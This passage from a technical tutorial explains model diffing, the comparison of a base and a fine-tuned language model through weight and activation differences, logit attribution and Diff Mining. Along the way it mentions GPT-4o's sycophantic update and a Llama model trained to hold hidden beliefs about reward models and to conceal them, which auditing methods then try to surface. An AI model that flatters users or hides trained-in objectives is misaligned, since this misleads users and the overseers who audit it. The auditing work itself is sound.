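# Comparing two models of the same architecture by weight differences, activation differences and direct logit attribution

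## Two checkpoints of one architecture and the parts they share

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make a new version, developers often take a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and train it further on new data. The new model has the same layers and matrices as the old one but different numbers in them, so one can ask where the numbers changed and what the changes do.

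In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, so that it agreed with users more often, even when they were wrong. Behavioural tests can establish that a model agrees more, but they cannot show which parts of the model changed or which of those changes produce the extra agreement. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken suggest that an internal comparison with the previous version might have flagged the problem before release. This is a conjecture, since their own experiments compared other models.

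Researchers call this kind of study model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post about the researcher who led that team. Hubinger was already considering following one model through its training as well as comparing finished models. Usage has since widened, and Jiralerspong and Bricken apply the term to models with entirely different architectures. With two checkpoints of one architecture, a simpler option is to subtract one model's numbers from the other's.

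The most familiar pair is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model that a developer trained from it. Post-training often has several stages, such as imitation of sample answers followed by reinforcement learning. Comparing the checkpoints before and after one stage can show whether a behaviour first appeared during that stage. A pair can also come from a single pre-training run. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks internal features across such snapshots. For all these pairs, "base model" will mean the earlier checkpoint and "fine-tuned model" the later one.

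### The model as a sum

Most current language models are decoder transformers. At every token position such a model keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding of the token, a vector $x_0$ that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds to the stream in two steps. Its attention heads, $H$ of them working in parallel, each add a vector $a_{\ell,h}$, where $\ell$ numbers the layer and $h$ the head. After them the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that acts on each position separately) adds a vector $m_\ell$. No component overwrites the stream; a later one can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. After all $L$ layers the stream is

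$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this way of writing the transformer standard in interpretability work. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1 + 1,024 + 32 = 1,057 terms in the sum. Each term comes from one component: the embedding, one head or one MLP layer. (Some models also have an attention output bias, which adds one constant vector per layer and belongs to no head.)

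A head at position $i$ computes

$$a_{\ell,h} = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, \tilde{x}_j ,$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the stream at position $j$ after the layer's input normalisation. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$; the head calculates them from two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Software usually stores the output matrices of all heads in a layer side by side as one large matrix, which hides the sum, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result.

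The MLP computes

$$m_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\tilde{x} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} .$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. The function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the unit adds to the stream when it is active.

| Part | Matrix | Shape |
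| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | $W_E$ | $d \times n_{\text{vocab}}$ |
| Each head | $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d$ |
| Each head | $W_O$ | $d \times d_{\text{head}}$ |
| Each MLP with $n$ hidden units | $W_{\text{in}}$ | $n \times d$ |
| Each MLP with $n$ hidden units | $W_{\text{out}}$ | $d \times n$ |
| Unembedding | $W_U$ | $n_{\text{vocab}} \times d$ |

Newer models differ slightly from this inventory. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama 3, for instance, has a gated MLP with a third matrix and uses grouped-query attention. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one $W_K$ and one $W_V$, so a change in a shared matrix affects every head in the group. Neither the gated MLP nor grouped-query attention changes the form of the sum.

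Equal architecture means that every matrix in the table has a partner of the same shape in the other model. With superscripts B for the base model and F for the fine-tuned one, the weight difference is $\Delta W = W^F - W^B$ for each matrix. If both models read the same tokens, the vectors can be subtracted as well, and since each stream is a sum, the difference between the two streams is the sum of the differences:

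$$\Delta x_L = \Delta x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta a_{\ell,h} + \Delta m_\ell\Big).$$

The terms add up, but they are not independent. The input to a head in layer 20 depends on the outputs of layers 1 to 19. If fine-tuning altered only layer 3, the weight difference of the layer-20 head would be zero, while its activation difference $\Delta a_{20,h}$ could be large. Comparing only weights or only activations would not show that the head's output changed while its weights stayed the same.

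### From the stream to tokens

After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. In the common variant called RMSNorm, the final norm is

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{g \odot x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $g$ is a learned vector of gains, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and usually adds a bias at the end.) The scores that come out are the logits, $z = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_L)$. Token $t$ has its own row $u_t$ in $W_U$, and its logit is the dot product $z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(x_L)$. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total.

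A single logit means little, because adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits, $z_A - z_B$, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right, and the reply must begin with "Yes" or "No". In this invented example, the base model gives "Yes" a logit of 11 and "No" a logit of 13, so the difference is −2 and "No" is about seven times as likely. The fine-tuned model gives 12.5 and 11.5, so the difference is +1 and "Yes" is about 2.7 times as likely. The shift of 3 measures how much more the fine-tuned model favors agreeing with the user on this prompt. Direct logit attribution divides a logit difference among the terms of the sum, which is complicated by the divisor $s(x_L)$ because it depends on all the terms.

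The same final step can be applied earlier. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the stream after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_\ell).$$

Barez and colleagues write the formula without the norm. It is safer to keep it, because dropping the gains $g$ can change which token ranks first, although dropping the divisor only rescales all the logits together and doesn't change their order. The lens produces a ranked list of tokens for every layer. In their survey's example, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rising to first by the end.

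The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores its information in the form the unembedding expects. Often it does not, especially in early layers, so a meaningless list of tokens is not evidence that the vector itself is meaningless. The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a learned affine map for each layer, fitted so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. According to the survey, this can make the readings skip intermediate steps and resemble the final answer too early. When two models are compared, separate maps for each are also one more thing that can differ between them. Neither lens shows that later layers use the information it reads out.

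### Why equal shapes are not enough

Subtracting one model's weights from another's is always possible when the shapes match. The difference's meaning depends on whether a given row of a matrix, say row 17, plays the same role in both models, and sharing an architecture does not guarantee that.

An MLP with two hidden units, two inputs, ReLU and no biases is enough to show the problem. Let

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

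For the input (1, 1) the hidden units take the values 3 and 2, and the output is (6, 11). Now swap the two units, which means swapping the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$W'_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden values are now 2 and 3, and the output is again (6, 11). It will be the same for every input, since the output adds up the units' contributions and the order of addition does not matter. Yet the weight difference is

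$$W'_{\text{in}} - W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. The norm of $W_{\text{in}}$ itself is only $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. The "change" is larger than the matrix, and nothing about the function has changed.

Real models have far more ways to change the weights without changing the output. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, so a small model with $d = 768$ has 3,072 units per layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. One can also reorder the heads in a layer. Inside a head, one can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing the head's output, because the output depends on these two matrices only through their product $W_O W_V$.

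Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate the embedding and everything else that writes to the stream by some rotation $R$, and undo the rotation in everything that reads from it, the model behaves as before. Their argument sets normalisation aside, but it also holds with RMSNorm once the gains $g$ are folded into the matrices that follow, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. Two such models would produce identical logits from streams that look unrelated. Reordering units therefore makes comparisons of weights unreliable, and rotation makes comparisons of both weights and residual streams unreliable. The logits remain comparable in both cases because the vocabulary fixes which entry belongs to which token.

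Nothing makes two models that start from different random weights end up with the same ordering or rotation. If two matrices have equal norm and unrelated entries, the norm of their difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one, however similarly the models behave. A ratio near 1.4 therefore mostly reflects the lack of a shared starting point, so it can also serve as a rough check on whether two models have one.

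Some researchers have tried to undo the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three algorithms that permute the units of one network to match those of another, so that the two can be merged by averaging their weights. For independently trained ResNets, a type of image classifier, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights after permutation. It also gives a counterexample showing that permutation is not always enough. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger performance drop after merging than *Git Re-Basin* did. Such alignment is itself a research problem, and its success with image classifiers is weak evidence for subtracting the weights of two unrelated language models.

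Common ancestry avoids the problem. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights, so unit 17 is initially the same unit in both models. Each training step then adds a small amount to each weight, and $\Delta W$ is the sum of those additions. No step shuffles the units or rotates the whole residual stream. The same reasoning applies to two models fine-tuned separately from one base. It becomes less reliable with more training between the checkpoints, because many small steps can change a unit completely. The comparison is therefore safer for a brief fine-tune than for two snapshots from opposite ends of pre-training.

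Lindsey and colleagues found some direct evidence that the correspondence holds in practice. They compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model using a crosscoder, a method that learns one dictionary of features from the activations of both models. A feature is a recurring pattern that ideally stands for one concept, and the crosscoder gives it a separate direction in each model's residual stream. The method does not force the two directions to agree. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and almost all the shared features had highly aligned directions. Lindsey and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and later research reviewed by Barez and colleagues found that crosscoders of this design can falsely label features as exclusive to one model. This problem casts more doubt on the few thousand model-specific features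 than on the alignment of the shared ones.

The exceptions are a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models had very low or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate these in depth, but suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. For these features, the activation difference can be large even though both models represent the same concept, so its size alone does not distinguish a concept whose direction has changed from a new concept.

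## Choosing the pair, the prompts and the controls

Subtracting weights makes sense only if one checkpoint descends from the other, and the name of a release is weak evidence of that. A direct check takes a few minutes. For each matrix and its partner, compute the cosine

$$\cos(W^B, W^F) = \frac{\sum_{ij} W^B_{ij} W^F_{ij}}{\lVert W^B\rVert_F\,\lVert W^F\rVert_F}.$$

The cosine between two unrelated matrices with $N$ entries that average zero is typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.0005 for four million entries. This check should exclude the norm layers' gains, because they are mostly positive and their cosine is therefore high for almost any two models.

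The preprint *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports the check on thirteen released pairs. All seven pairs of a base model and its instruct version had a cosine of at least 0.99. Three specialist models for code and mathematics, which their developers had trained on far more data, had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases.

If the weight difference is at right angles to the base weights and $r$ times as large, the cosine between the base and the further-trained weights is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A cosine of 0.99 then corresponds to a change about 14% as large as the base weights. For the two code specialists the change was about 90% as large, which would give a cosine of 0.74 if it were at right angles. The measured values are lower, so the extra training must also have removed part of the base weights. A cosine of 0.20 is still hundreds of times what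 chance would give, so the specialists clearly descend from their bases, but it is much less safe to assume that each of their units still does the same job.

Altaf got an unexpected result for OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on sample answers) had a cosine of 0.00 with the main revision of the released base model, over all 112 matrices. The two do not even share an initialisation. Altaf found the SFT checkpoint's actual parent in a side branch of the repository. It was the last checkpoint of a third "mid-training" run, and its cosine with the SFT checkpoint was 0.995. The model card does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

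Without the cosine, this mistake would have been easy to miss. As a fraction of the maximum, the stable rank (a measure of how far a few directions dominate a matrix) was 0.077 for the difference between the two unrelated models, 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for random noise. Anyone who checked only the stable rank would have mistaken the difference for an ordinary fine-tune. The size of the difference would have revealed the mistake, as it would for any two unrelated models.

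A relative that is not the parent can also have a high cosine with the fine-tuned model. The final checkpoints of the first two mid-training runs reached 0.991 with the SFT model, so they would also have passed a threshold of 0.99. If one subtracts such a sibling by mistake, $\Delta W$ includes the sibling's own training with the sign reversed, and one will wrongly attribute that part to the fine-tuning. It is best to compute the cosine for every candidate, take the highest, and then check the choice against the documentation.

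The cosine can also miss real descent. In the two-unit MLP of the previous section, swapping the units left the function unchanged, yet the cosine between the old and new $W_{\text{in}}$ is 2/15, or 0.13. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use a more suitable test. It pairs each row of one model's matrix with the most similar row of the other's and checks whether the pairing keeps the rows in their original order. Among 21 models of the Llama 2 architecture, their tests identified all 69 related pairs, including one with Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training. Deliberately shuffling the units after fine-tuning can defeat this version, so Zhu and colleagues add another that aligns the units first but doesn't give exact p-values. If only outputs are available, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) treats similarity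 to the supposed parent as evidence only where it exceeds similarity to a set of control models.

### Tokenizer, template and precision

Both models must assign the same token ID to the same piece of text. Encoding a few hundred varied strings with both tokenizers and comparing the resulting IDs will expose most mismatches. Developers often add special tokens during fine-tuning. If they appended them to the end of the vocabulary, the old rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices still correspond, and the comparison can use those rows. If existing token IDs have changed, the list of "most changed" tokens has no common theme. If the tokenizers differ only in how they split words, activation differences jump at the first word they split differently and stay high afterwards.

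Chat models expect a template, a fixed wrapping of special tokens around each turn of the conversation. Base models often come without one; for SmolLM2-360M, Altaf borrowed the instruct version's template. The format can matter a great deal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 64.5% in its own template. When Altaf added the same post-training update to the base model's attention and MLP matrices and used the base model's plain-text prompt, the score was 19.9%. Most of the answers ran into the length limit, because the model wrote long chat-style reasoning. (This hybrid also kept the base model's embeddings, so the format is not the whole explanation.)

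For an internal comparison, both models should get the same template, even though its special tokens may be rare in the base model's training data. The largest differences may then occur on the template tokens and reflect only that rarity. Repeating the comparison on plain text tests for this. Some templates also insert a default system message without notice, so it helps to print the final token list once.

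Rounding can also keep weights from changing during training. Most released checkpoints use bf16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. The Adam optimizer usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, which was 0.00002 in Altaf's reported runs. If the weights stay in bf16 during training, a weight near 0.02 can stay unchanged through a thousand steps.

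This happened in Altaf's first runs, where 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. For the reported runs, Altaf kept the weights in 32 bits and used bf16 only for the computation, and at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged. Someone who skips this check may conclude that the new behaviour needs only the few weights that changed, when the number format kept the others from changing.

Rounding at release has a similar effect, and one sign of it is a large share of entries in $\Delta W$ that are exactly zero. In most of the instruct releases Altaf measured, 1.5 to 3% of entries were zero. The share was 14% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 39% and 52% for the last two post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, which changed the weights by under half a percent. Altaf also simulated the rounding error and found that only 13% and 3% of the directions in those two updates were stronger than rounding alone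 could produce. A zero entry means that the two files store the same number, but training may still have changed the weight before it was rounded.

Rounding also affects activations. Each bf16 operation can be off by up to 0.4%, and the error accumulated over many layers may be as large as the effect of a light fine-tune. A simple check is to run the base model twice with different batch sizes and compare the activations. Any difference is the noise floor, and if it is large there is a bug.

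### One text for both models

It is tempting to let each model answer the prompt and then compare their activations on the answers. That mixes two effects. Write $f^B(x)$ and $f^F(x)$ for the internal vector of each model on text $x$, and $x_B$ and $x_F$ for the texts that the two models write. Then

$$f^F(x_F) - f^B(x_B) = \big[f^F(x_F) - f^B(x_F)\big] + \big[f^B(x_F) - f^B(x_B)\big].$$

Only the first bracketed term comes from the change in weights. The second is a difference the base model would show between any two different texts, and it can easily be the larger term.

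*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, while the original model's averaged 496. Most of the original's answers reach position 200, but few of the fine-tuned model's do. Averaging over whole answers would compare short replies with long essays, and a "component for risky advice" found that way could just as well track length.

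One model generates the text and both process it, so the choice of generator matters. Text from the base model seldom reaches a point where the new behaviour has begun, while text from the fine-tuned model contains answers the base model would rarely have generated. It is sensible to use both kinds of text and keep the results separate. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this to compare output distributions. It runs each completion through both models and uses the distribution of the model that generated it as the reference. It also averages separately over factual claims that the evidence supports and claims that it does not, so that a change in one group of tokens is not hidden by the rest.

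The first positions need separate treatment. A token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so if every text starts with the same beginning-of-text token, the activations there are identical in every text, and a thousand prompts provide only one distinct observation. In many transformers this position is also an outlier, because heads with nothing useful to attend to put their attention there and the residual stream grows far larger than elsewhere. Pooling it with the rest can produce a mean activation difference that mostly describes one token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found that the distribution of the largest logit changes could also differ strongly across the first five positions, in fine-tunes of both a small Qwen model and Llama 3.3 70B. I would keep these positions but report their numbers in a separate row.

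### Finding the positions and tokens worth attributing

Attribution needs a specific prompt, a position in it and a pair of tokens. Comparing outputs is the cheapest way to find them. The usual measure at each position is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^F\,\|\,p^B) = \sum_t p^F(t)\,\log\frac{p^F(t)}{p^B(t)},$$

which is zero when the models agree exactly. Jacob and Santiago, in a preliminary two-week study of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, also use the single terms of this sum. The token with the largest $p^F(t)\log(p^F(t)/p^B(t))$ is the one that fine-tuning raised most, and swapping F and B gives the one it lowered most.

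In the Sydney example of the previous section, if "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.12 to 0.73. The KL divergence is 1.01, with "Yes" contributing 1.33 and "No" contributing −0.32. With the models swapped, "No" has the largest term, 1.05. Together, the two calculations identify "Yes" and "No" as the pair whose logit difference one should attribute.

A single token of this kind can change the rest of an answer. On one inappropriate prompt, Jacob and Santiago found a position where the chat model wrote "you" and the base model gave an opening quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the offending phrase in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark and in 71% when it continued from "you", so the token explains part of the refusal but clearly not all of it.

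Two models can diverge strongly at a position without differing in an important way. Kempf and colleagues ranked positions in answers from two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by the KL divergence divided by the sum of both distributions' entropies. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where both models are confident and disagree. The highest-ranked differences were mostly in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around formulas, and headings or bold text. Someone still has to read the ranked positions to find the differences that matter.

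KL divergence also gives little weight to rare tokens. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its term in the sum is only 0.05, although the token has become a hundred times as likely. The change in its logit, $\Delta z_t = z^F_t - z^B_t$, is about 4.6 if the other logits stay the same. Logit changes therefore show shifts among unlikely tokens before those shifts affect what the model writes. Because adding a constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, logit changes can be compared between positions only after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary. Log-probabilities can be used instead.

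### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues build a search method on these logit changes. In the extraction stage, both models read the first $T$ tokens of $N$ ordinary texts, and the method records $\Delta z_t$ for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In the aggregation stage, it takes the $K$ tokens with the largest increase at each position and counts how often each token appears in these sets. They recommend defaults of $N = 1{,}000$, $T = 30$ and $K = 100$. Counting worked better than taking means or medians of the logit changes, which gave noisy results or none.

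Kocher and colleagues' main test model is a Qwen3 1.7B that they fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. On web text unrelated to baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. They also diluted the baking documents with up to twice as much ordinary pre-training text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on activation differences. An alternative aggregation method, non-negative matrix factorisation, groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. On a model with false facts about both cakes and code comments, it gave one cluster for baking, one for code and a third of capitalised word fragments, which Kocher and colleagues trace to the headings of the synthetic training documents.

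A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then trained to conceal them. The top tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and several chemical elements, and Kocher and colleagues match tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. That is impressive for a single pass over web text, but they already had the list of beliefs when they made the matches. An auditor who sees "calcium", "sodium" and "copper" learns that something about chemistry changed, but can't infer from the tokens alone that the model was trained to believe reward models give high scores to answers that quote atomic numbers in brackets.

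For most of the 52 beliefs, the paper reports no related token from web text. Some beliefs showed up only with other kinds of text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which belong to a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds". A behaviour can leave no trace if its trigger is absent from the texts, and the basic count covers only tokens that rise. Sycophancy would probably be hard to detect too, because agreeing with the user has no vocabulary of its own beyond a few words like "Yes" and "right".

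### Control fine-tunes and prompt sets

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base will pick up everything that fine-tuning changed, including many things besides the behaviour that someone wants to explain. In the risky-advice model of Kempf and colleagues, one automated comparison found harmful advice in 3.4% of answer pairs and shorter answers in 83%. Kocher and colleagues noticed that mixing pre-training text into their fine-tunes often raised pornographic tokens, unrelated to the implanted facts.

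A control fine-tune helps separate these effects. It starts from the same base and is trained the same way, but on matched data that lacks the behaviour. For sycophancy, the control data could be the same conversations with replies that politely correct the user. Changes that appear in both fine-tunes probably come from learning the format, the length or the topic.

It is hard to match fine-tunes on both training tokens and optimizer steps. Altaf gave each fine-tune the same number of tokens, but the Python files were long, so the code runs took about 700 steps, compared with 1,850 for instruction data. Matching the steps instead required about 2.6 times as many tokens. The closest match in the preprint is for preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Altaf trained a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On held-out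 pairs, the real run preferred the chosen answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, so the control had not learned the preference. Even so, the two weight updates were almost alike in size and shape. Altaf also repeated the main runs with a second seed and data sample, which is necessary because even two fine-tunes with the same aim will differ somewhat.

Outsiders who study a released model usually lack its training data, so they cannot make a proper control. The best substitute is another fine-tune of the same base model, though it will differ from the studied model in many ways at once.

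The prompts need their own controls, including a set that has been checked to show the behaviour. Kempf and colleagues also studied a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected this on 1,000 real chatbot prompts. Only 57 of those prompts were suitable for showing the assumption, and even on those it appeared in under 7% of answers from either model. It did appear when they asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" An internal comparison on the 1,000 prompts would have averaged over text in which the behaviour almost never occurred.

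The near-miss prompts should resemble the first set as closely as possible without calling for the behaviour. The table gives invented values for how far the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" shifts from its value in the base model.

| Prompt | Fine-tuned model | Control fine-tune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User claims that Sydney is the capital and asks for confirmation | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| User claims that Canberra is the capital and asks for confirmation | +0.6 | +0.5 |
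| User asks whether Sydney is the capital, with no claim | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The fine-tuned model shifts by 2.4 more on the false claim than on the true one, while the control shifts by 0.1 less. About 2.5 of the original 3.0 is therefore specific to agreeing with false claims. If the fine-tuned model's value in the second row had been +2.9, the natural interpretation would be that it had learned to say "Yes" more often, and any heads found by attribution would be heads for saying "Yes".

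The third set is unrelated text, such as ordinary web pages, which shows how far the model has drifted in general. A component that changes as much on this text as on the sycophancy prompts is a poor candidate for explaining the behaviour. All three sets should be large enough to split in half, with one half used to find the prompts with the largest divergence and the other used for measurements. Measuring on prompts picked for their divergence would guarantee large numbers, partly by luck.

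## Measuring how much the weights changed

The simplest thing to measure about a difference $\Delta W = W^F - W^B$ is its size. The relative weight change is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W^B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm. If $\rho$ is 0.08, the change is 8% as large as the base matrix. The cosine between $W^B$ and $W^F$ adds something that $\rho$ leaves out. If training multiplied every weight by 1.1, $\rho$ would be 0.1 and the cosine exactly 1, because the matrix has only grown. A change of the same size at right angles to the base matrix gives a cosine of 0.995.

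Both measures are best calculated for each matrix separately and then averaged by layer and by matrix type (query, key, value, output and the MLP matrices). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP matrices hold 88% of the weights in each layer, so a single number for all the matrices would mostly describe the MLPs, and even a large change in the small key and value matrices would barely affect it. The embeddings need their own row. Altaf left them out of the measurements but notes that post-training changed them by 13% in Qwen3-0.6B.

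For the seven pairs of a base model and its instruct version in Altaf's preprint, $\rho$ was between 1.2% and 12.7%. For the three code and mathematics specialists, it was between 89% and 156%. OLMo 2 1B has published checkpoints between its post-training stages, so the change from each stage can be measured separately. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the weights by 9.8%, the preference training after it by 0.4%, and the final reinforcement learning by 0.3%. A small update can still change a model's behavior. In Altaf's own preference run, the update was about an eighth as large as the SFT update before it, and the model still learned to prefer the chosen answers on held-out pairs.

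The learning rate and the number of steps predict most of the distance that weights move in training. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so unless the gradients keep pointing the same way, a weight drifts roughly as if it took independent random steps as large as the learning rate. After $n$ steps it is about $\sqrt{n}$ learning rates from its start. Altaf lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which reduces $\sqrt{n}$ to about $\sqrt{3n/8}$. The preference run took about 570 steps at a peak rate of 0.000005, so this estimate gives a typical change of 0.000073 per weight. The norm in the preprint, 1.37 over 358 million weights, corresponds to 0.000072. For the SFT run the estimate is 0.00053 and the measured value 0.00055. In the run on Wikipedia text, the weights moved about 20% further than the estimate, so the data has some effect.

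### Entries that did not change

Another simple measure is the share of entries in $\Delta W$ that are zero. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning (RL), counting preference training such as direct preference optimization (DPO) as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were still the same after 8,000 steps of RL directly on the base model. The unchanged weights were spread evenly over layers and matrix types, except that the normalisation layers hardly changed.

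Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, to test whether the other weights matter. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the originals (41.9 against 40.3 for one, 72.2 against 69.8 for the other), and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched those of the originals. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that RL works by changing a small subnetwork and leaves the rest effectively unchanged.

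Rounding may explain much of this, because the checkpoints are in bf16, which is too coarse to record small changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect at each step with a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 30B model in five RL settings and attributes the sparsity to the conversion from 32 bits to bf16.

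Those figures are for single steps, but small changes can add up over a run if the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. By the drift estimate above, 400 random steps at a constant learning rate of 0.000003 move a weight by about 0.00006. That is half the gap between bf16 values near 0.02, so about two thirds of the weights of that size would still round back to where they started. This crude calculation assumes no subnetwork, and the share it gives is within the range that researchers find in released RL models. It also fits the result for the normalisation layers. If their gains are near 1, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, and a light RL run is unlikely to move a gain across such a gap.

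The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance used to compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two bf16 values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that for weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, so this method misses some real changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance relative to each weight's size, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. On a newer set of models, they found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT, so the gap between the two remains with a better count. Most of the apparent sparsity in RL disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

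Zhu and colleagues still think that rounding only amplifies a real preference for certain weights. In five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer had an overlap of about 0.58 (shared entries divided by all entries that changed in either run), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changed entries also formed bands along rows and columns. After the researchers rotated or reordered parts of a layer without altering the model's function, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. I don't find this decisive, because small weights need only a small change to reach the next bf16 value, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues also found more small weights among the changed entries than expected by chance. Rotating a matrix changes which of its entries are small, so this simpler explanation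 would also account for the loss of overlap, although it doesn't obviously account for the bands.

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed another cause, which is that training on text close to what the model already writes requires few weight changes. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these comparisons use public checkpoints, so the learning rates may also differ. Until someone repeats them with the learning rate and number of steps fixed, a high share of unchanged weights is better evidence of small updates than of a special subnetwork.

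### Singular values and five kinds of rank

Two updates of equal size can have very different shapes. One may push every input in the same direction, while another changes thousands of directions a little. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this visible. It writes an $m \times n$ matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

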